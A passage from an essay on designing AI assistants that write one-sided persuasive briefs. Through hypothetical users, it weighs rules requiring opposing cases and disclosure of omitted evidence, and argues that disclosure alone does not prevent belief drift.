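A designer might require the assistant to offer the opposing case with every one-sided brief. The voter would then get a link to the case against rent control, feel reassured that it was there, and vote without opening it. The designer could make him read it before he saw the brief he wanted, but the same rule would make the campaigner read a case she already knows.

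Under the most promising amendment, the user sets the objective and the assistant shows how it chose the evidence, including how much it left out. The loyalist's morning summary would meet this standard if it ended with a line such as "I left out three stories critical of your party," which would also remind him every day that the filter was on.

The campaigner is a counterexample to this version. Suppose her brief states at the top that it argues one side and lists how many studies support each side. She reads and understands this, then spends the next two weeks presenting the brief's arguments to her neighbours. If she responds as the debaters did, she will still become a little more confident that rent control works, even though nobody has hidden anything from her.
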